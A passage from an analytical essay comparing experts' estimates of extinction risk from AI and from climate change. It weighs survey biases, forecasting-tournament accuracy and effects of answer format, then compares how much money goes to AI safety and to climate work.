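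AI researchers also disagree about matters much closer to their work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were divided over whether AI could set off a cycle of accelerating self-improvement. The gap between tasks and occupations in the 2016 survey also persists. According to Portfolio, researchers in the latest round gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2042, but of automating every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is hard to explain. If researchers' answers about their own subject vary this much with the wording, their answers about human survival probably do too.

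AI researchers' estimates still deserve some weight. Extinction from AI requires very capable systems that people can't control, and these researchers have a better idea than most of whether such systems are coming. Their estimates also show that worry isn't limited to people outside the field. But their worries may concern matters outside their expertise. Most of the 103 AI researchers whom the trade outlet Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 saw the major risks in how people might use AI and what it might do to society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

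Climate scientists have also been wrong about their own subject. Ten of the 14 experts in the 2010 interviews gave more than a 17 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. The IPCC has since concluded that it is unlikely to exceed 5 °C, so if the IPCC's later range is right, most of these experts gave the worst values too much weight. New evidence improved their estimates, but experts on AI takeover can't count on similar evidence arriving in time to matter.

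Relying on each hazard's own specialists can also mislead. In the tournament, AI experts gave AI extinction about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement notes that experts on nuclear weapons gave nuclear extinction 0.55 percent, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. People who spend their careers on a danger may understand it better, or may have chosen the career because the danger frightened them. Either way, it isn't fair to compare AI experts' estimates of AI risk with a philosopher's estimate of climate risk. If climate scientists' estimate were eight times Ord's, his hundredfold gap between AI and climate risk would shrink to about twelvefold.

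Participants who gave a high figure for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, so their estimates partly reflect temperament rather than knowledge of each hazard. The cleanest comparison would come from asking the same people about AI and climate change on the same scale. Ord estimated both risks on one scale, but his figures are one person's judgment.

### Who answers

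About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as the greatest threat of the century, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts had also volunteered for months of debate about threats to humanity's survival. A commenter on the announcement puts their dropout rate at 51 percent, against 19 percent for superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. No one has tested this, but the 29 AI experts are unlikely to be typical of their field.

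Self-selection can greatly change a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median estimate was around 50 percent, ten times what AI researchers had said in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but most of the gap surely reflects who chose to attend.

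Self-selection could also inflate the AI Impacts figures, since only 15 percent of the people it contacted in 2023 replied, and 10 percent in 2024. Response rates this low can't rule out bias of any size, so the case against a large bias has to rest on how people came to reply. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach at six venues, offered payment, and described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. About 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among researchers who had given little or very little thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm about it.

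Enthusiasts, then, don't account for the 5 percent figure. But if researchers who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as those who have, the figure may reflect little knowledge of any kind, which makes it hard to treat as expert judgement. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and a reason for more dedicated analysis, which seems about right.

Other biases point in different directions. Women were less likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. People who took their first degrees in Asia were also less likely to reply, and gave higher estimates of risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less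 than they used to.

Field's sample also has a selection problem, since most of his safety researchers, who numbered only about ten, came from a fellowship programme in which he took part. He found that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Of all participants, 63 percent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources. Field concludes that people working on AI safety should explain their concepts better. But causation could run the other way, because people who already find a danger plausible go and read about it. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods.

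People also commonly suspect a financial motive. A company that calls its product dangerous makes it sound powerful, and someone paid to reduce a risk has a motive to think it large. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the chance is at least 10 percent and calls that "ridiculously high".

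But employers have a motive to think the risk small, because a frightened public will ask for regulation. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, accused it and OpenAI of playing down the power of what they were building. Field's figures don't fit the marketing theory either. Industry staff agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5), followed by academics (3.27) and safety researchers (1.57). Only about 18 people from industry took part, so this is weak evidence at best. Climate science had a better check, because Exxon's projections agreed with the academic ones. For AI, the superforecasters may be the nearest thing to a disinterested party, since their careers don't depend on either hazard, and they gave the lower numbers.

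### Percentages and odds

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 2 percent. Later it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". This change in the question lowered the median by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

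One explanation is that people seldom see percentages outside the range of 1 to 99. Someone who thinks AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write "2 percent" because it looks tiny on that scale, but would never have written "1 in 50". The opposite distortion is also possible, because the list of examples included the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States, which may have pulled the answers down. The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects. Commenters have proposed giving the rare examples as percentages and common ones, such as rolling a five, as odds.

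Even estimates given as ordinary percentages are unstable. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey of Americans in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15 percent, though the most common answer was about 1 percent.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already considered their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect could be far smaller than a factor of 600,000 and still be very large. If the format inflated the AI experts' 3 percent by only a hundredfold, their real estimate would be 1 in 3,300, which is lower than Ord's estimate for climate change. Running the test on AI researchers would cost little, and the AI Impacts medians will be hard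 to interpret until someone runs it.

The answer format affects the ranking less than the numbers. In percentages, the graduates thought extinction from any cause was two and a half times as likely as extinction from AI (5 percent and 2 percent). In odds, they thought it was twice as likely (1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million). But an AI figure that one person gave as a percentage can't be compared with a climate figure that someone else gave as odds, as people do when they set the AI Impacts survey beside Halstead's 1 in 100,000. Ord's table avoids this problem because he used odds for every hazard, down to 1 in a billion for exploding stars, and he still put AI at 1 in 10.

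### The first accuracy check

The tournament could not reward forecasters in 2100 for being right about extinction, so on its distant questions it rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. The superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088 percent, and the best experts put it at 0.24 percent, both far below the medians of their groups. Good judges may worry less, but the top expert group had only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other members of a small community who have talked about forecasting together for years.

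By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The institute looked up the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
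| Score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four. Multiplying the ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1, but all four results reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. Multiplying them would be the same error as counting each new study of heat deaths as fresh evidence.

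Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but this time their optimism made them less accurate. So AI experts may have forecast AI better because they understand it, or only because specialists expect progress and AI happened to progress quickly. The slow progress in hydrogen and carbon capture is mildly bad news for the climate, though solar and wind power have beaten forecasts and affect emissions far more today.

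Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the average participant did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Combining forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Most importantly for deference, participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. The most accurate participants were about as worried about extinction as the others, so the first results don't show which group to trust.

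Readers can still revise the superforecasters' estimate using the superforecasters' own reasoning. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, but extinction at 1 percent if artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) arrived by 2070. Hadshar notes that the second question didn't define extinction in detail. It also didn't require AI to be the cause, so 1 percent may overstate the rise. Someone who now considers such AI nearly certain by 2070 should move towards that figure. The AI experts went from 2 to 6 percent on the same questions. Most of their disagreement with the superforecasters would therefore remain even if both groups agreed on when powerful AI will come, because it concerns what that AI would do.

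The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that he will, and experts gave 9 percent. Other questions cover global temperature and the share of electricity from solar and wind.

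## From ranking risks to dividing money and attention

Some critics object less to the numbers in Ord's table than to their effect on budgets. They fear that ranking AI first will take money from a proven problem and give it to an imagined one. That would follow if people had to fund hazards in order of probability. But priorities also depend on whether more money would help. A very likely hazard may be impossible to influence, or so well funded already that more money would hardly matter.

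### What an extra dollar buys

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) ranks problems by their scale, by how much others neglect them and by how readily people can make progress. For a possible catastrophe, these considerations combine into one formula:

value of an extra dollar = L × P × r / S

L is the loss if the catastrophe happens and P is its probability. S is what people already spend each year to prevent it, and r is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Ord's table gives estimates only for P.

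In this invented example, the two catastrophes would be equally bad, r is 0.1 for both, and a donor has $10 million to give.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| Current yearly spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Increase in spending from the donation | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of the risk this removes | 0.01% | 1% |
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

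The donation does ten times as much good on hazard B as on hazard A, although B is only a tenth as likely. If B were much harder to influence, with r at 0.005, the donation would lower its probability by only 1 in 200,000, and A would be the better choice.

### What people already spend

World climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024 and reached about $2.1 trillion in 2025, according to the research group Climate Policy Initiative (2026). *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, the group's full report (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), covers public and private money for cutting emissions or adapting to warming. The total includes $332 billion that households spent on things like electric cars and solar panels, and excludes insurance, guarantees and the resale of existing assets. More than 60 percent of it is private, and much of that is investment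 made for profit.

The totals depend heavily on definitions. IRENA and CPI's *Global landscape of energy transition finance 2025* (2025) puts investment in the energy transition alone at $2.4 trillion for 2024, more than the other count's total for all climate finance.

The count for AI safety is much rougher. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a forum digest of eleven grant-makers, lists donations totaling about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Many entries are best guesses, and some grants appear twice. The digest also leaves out government spending and AI companies' spending on their own safety work. *A genealogy of AI safety*, one author's dataset, adds about $310 million from public bodies over several years, half of it from Britain's AI Security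 Institute.

On these figures, the world spends nearly 4,000 times as much on climate change as donors give to AI safety, but the climate figure includes money people spend on cars. It is fairer to compare donations to each cause. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion for cutting emissions in 2024, or 21 to 33 times the AI safety donations of 2025.

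A gap of that size can outweigh a difference in probability. The forum critic's estimate of the AI risk, 1 in 2,000, is half of Ord's figure for climate change. If L and r were the same for both hazards, the critic should still expect the next dollar donated to AI safety to reduce existential risk 10 to 17 times as much as the next dollar donated to climate work. With the donations expected for 2026, the advantage falls to three to five times.

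But there is little reason to think r is the same. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* considers climate change easier to make progress on than many other global risks, because emissions are a clear measure of success and governments have long experience of what lowers them. Nobody has measured how much a safety grant lowers the chance of an AI takeover, and a grant might even raise it. Open Philanthropy's largest AI safety grant of 2017 was $30 million in general support for OpenAI, which went on to build some of the world's most capable models. If the grant sped up the development of dangerous systems more than it made them safe, r was negative.

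Returns also don't always diminish as budgets grow. Abraham and colleagues report that the cost of solar electricity fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2024, so a dollar spent on solar now buys far more. But once solar power is cheap, ordinary investors will pay for most of it, and a donor adds little. Energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95 percent of the money for cutting emissions. In 2024, industry received only $29 billion, and farming, forestry and fisheries received $21 billion. A donor who studies the question might find work in these less-funded sectors that is a better use of money than both a typical climate project and a typical AI safety project.

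One objection to the method is that it measures neglect by effort instead of results. Abraham and colleagues estimate that cutting emissions fast enough for the 1.5 °C limit would take an average of $7.8 trillion a year until 2030, about four times what the world spends. Measured by that shortfall, climate change is badly neglected. The shortfall is a good argument for spending more, but it doesn't show how much the next dollar would achieve, and nobody has a comparable estimate of what making AI safe would cost.

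### Whether AI takes money from climate change

World climate finance doubled between 2019 and 2024, while AI risk went from an obscure subject to front-page news. ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* reports that giving rose 30 percent in 2024 alone. These totals show no sign that concern about AI has reduced climate budgets, though they can't rule out that climate giving would have grown faster without the competition.

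Growth in climate finance has since slowed, to 6 percent in 2024 and perhaps 2.5 percent in 2025. Abraham and colleagues attribute much of the latest slowdown to China, where uncertainty about new prices for renewable power held back investment. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) reports that development aid to poor countries also fell by 23.3 percent in 2025, the largest yearly drop on record, and that the United States accounted for 70 percent of the decline. Aid fell by about $53 billion, nearly a hundred times that year's AI safety donations. Even if all of those donations had come out of climate budgets, they would explain very little of the shortage.

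### Whether AI takes attention

Attention is harder to measure than money. In 2023 Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* that making AI extinction a global priority would probably distract people from more pressing matters such as climate change. They reasoned that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that they take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Others, including the *Nature* editorial that *Big Bang, Low Bar* responds to, complained that the focus on extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms.

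*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this second version in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI destroying humanity. Others read about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not every experiment asked all three questions.

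The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which points towards distraction. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

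This is good evidence against a strong, immediate distraction effect. It is weaker evidence about newsrooms and parliaments, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The article also reports no results on concern about climate change. Researchers could test the distraction claim more directly by showing people the same headlines and then asking them to divide a fixed sum among AI safety, climate change and other causes.

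A 2023 forum post surveyed indicators of the same crowding out in the real world after that spring's burst of publicity about AI extinction. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Prominent critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and the Ford Foundation gave new grants to two organisations that work on those harms. Most Google search trends showed no clear effect, although interest in copyright seemed to fall slightly. The exception was the British government's AI summit, where three of the four discussions of risks covered threats to human survival.

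The survey's author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who stress present harms. The author admits that each indicator is weak, and several covered only a few months. Both the indicators and the experiments concern other AI issues, so neither shows what happens to attention to climate change. The author did find a parallel within environmentalism, where the few people who care mainly about problems such as habitat loss complain that climate change absorbs all the attention.

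### Harm that falls now

The ranking can be unjust even if it takes nothing from climate budgets. The simplest such objection is that extinction isn't the only thing that matters. 80,000 Hours cites a study by R. Daniel Bressler, who estimated that climate change would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reached 4.1 °C, and 9 million if it stayed at 2.4 °C. The 1 in 1,000 extinction risk in Ord's table amounts to 8 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. So for someone who counts only people living this century, even Bressler's lower figure matters more than that risk.

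By the same arithmetic, AI's chance of causing extinction would have to be about 1 in 900 for its expected death toll to match 9 million, and about 1 in 100 to match 83 million. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260, falls between the two. A person who shares their estimate and ignores future generations could reasonably put either problem first, even before counting AI disasters that leave survivors.

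Counting deaths leaves out who caused them. If a company's dam bursts and floods a village, the company owes the villagers for the damage, even if the same money would save more lives through a malaria programme. Poor countries can make a similar claim on the countries that emitted most of the carbon dioxide. The least developed countries received $36 billion of climate finance in 2024, less than 2 percent of the world total, and $64 billion went to adaptation worldwide. International public climate finance for the least developed countries fell by 24 percent that year. On this view, rich countries are behind on a debt, and they owe it even if a charitable donation of the same size could do more good elsewhere.

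McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, shows how much the two ways of thinking differ. MacAskill writes of "great progress" on climate change, while the philosopher Henry Shue calls the political response "shamefully and pathetically unambitious". Both are describing the same record, but MacAskill compares it with the warming people once expected and Shue compares it with what governments owed. McLaughlin also points out that many Indigenous peoples have already suffered the loss of life, land and culture that others fear for humanity as a whole. Ranking risks by whether humanity would survive them gives no weight to the loss of a particular people.

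McLaughlin suggests that the worst cases of climate change matter to justice because they affect how far people may go in resisting governments and companies that refuse to act. He doesn't assume that climate change is likely to cause extinction.

Concern for justice doesn't automatically favor climate change, however. A few companies are building advanced AI and, if the warnings are right, exposing billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. Those people have a complaint against the companies much like the one that low-lying islands have against large emitters, except that the islands are already being damaged. Someone concerned mainly with the suffering of the poor also has other urgent problems to weigh. 80,000 Hours considers climate change roughly comparable to the general problem of improving health worldwide, since preventable diseases also fall hardest on poor countries.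 The reply is that rich countries bear a responsibility for climate change that they don't bear for diseases such as malaria, which they did not cause.

### Ranking climate change lower and doing more about it

Someone can rank climate change below AI as an extinction risk and still want far more done about climate change. When 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its list of the most pressing problems in 2024, it said in the same article that society should in general devote more resources to it. It also noted that the IPCC had called for three to six times the current funding. Its ranking is only about where one more person can do the most good, given what everyone else is doing.

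The two causes also compete less than the charge implies. ClimateWorks puts donations for cutting emissions at about 2.1 percent of all giving worldwide, and AI safety gets around a tenth of a percent at most, so nearly 98 percent goes to neither. Both could grow several times over by drawing money from other causes. Many of the most useful measures don't rely on donations. A legislature can tax carbon and require safety tests for AI models in the same year, and a voter can support both.

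The two fields do compete for individual workers. A graduate who takes a job in AI safety on 80,000 Hours' advice isn't available to work on batteries, and the advice is meant to have that effect. The organisation defends it by citing diminishing returns, arguing that the hundredth person to join a field usually achieves more than the hundred-thousandth. That defence has to be checked as budgets change. If AI safety donations tripled again in 2027 while climate donations fell to half their 2024 level, the two would be nearly equal on ClimateWorks' lower estimate, and neglect would no longer be much of a reason to prefer AI.
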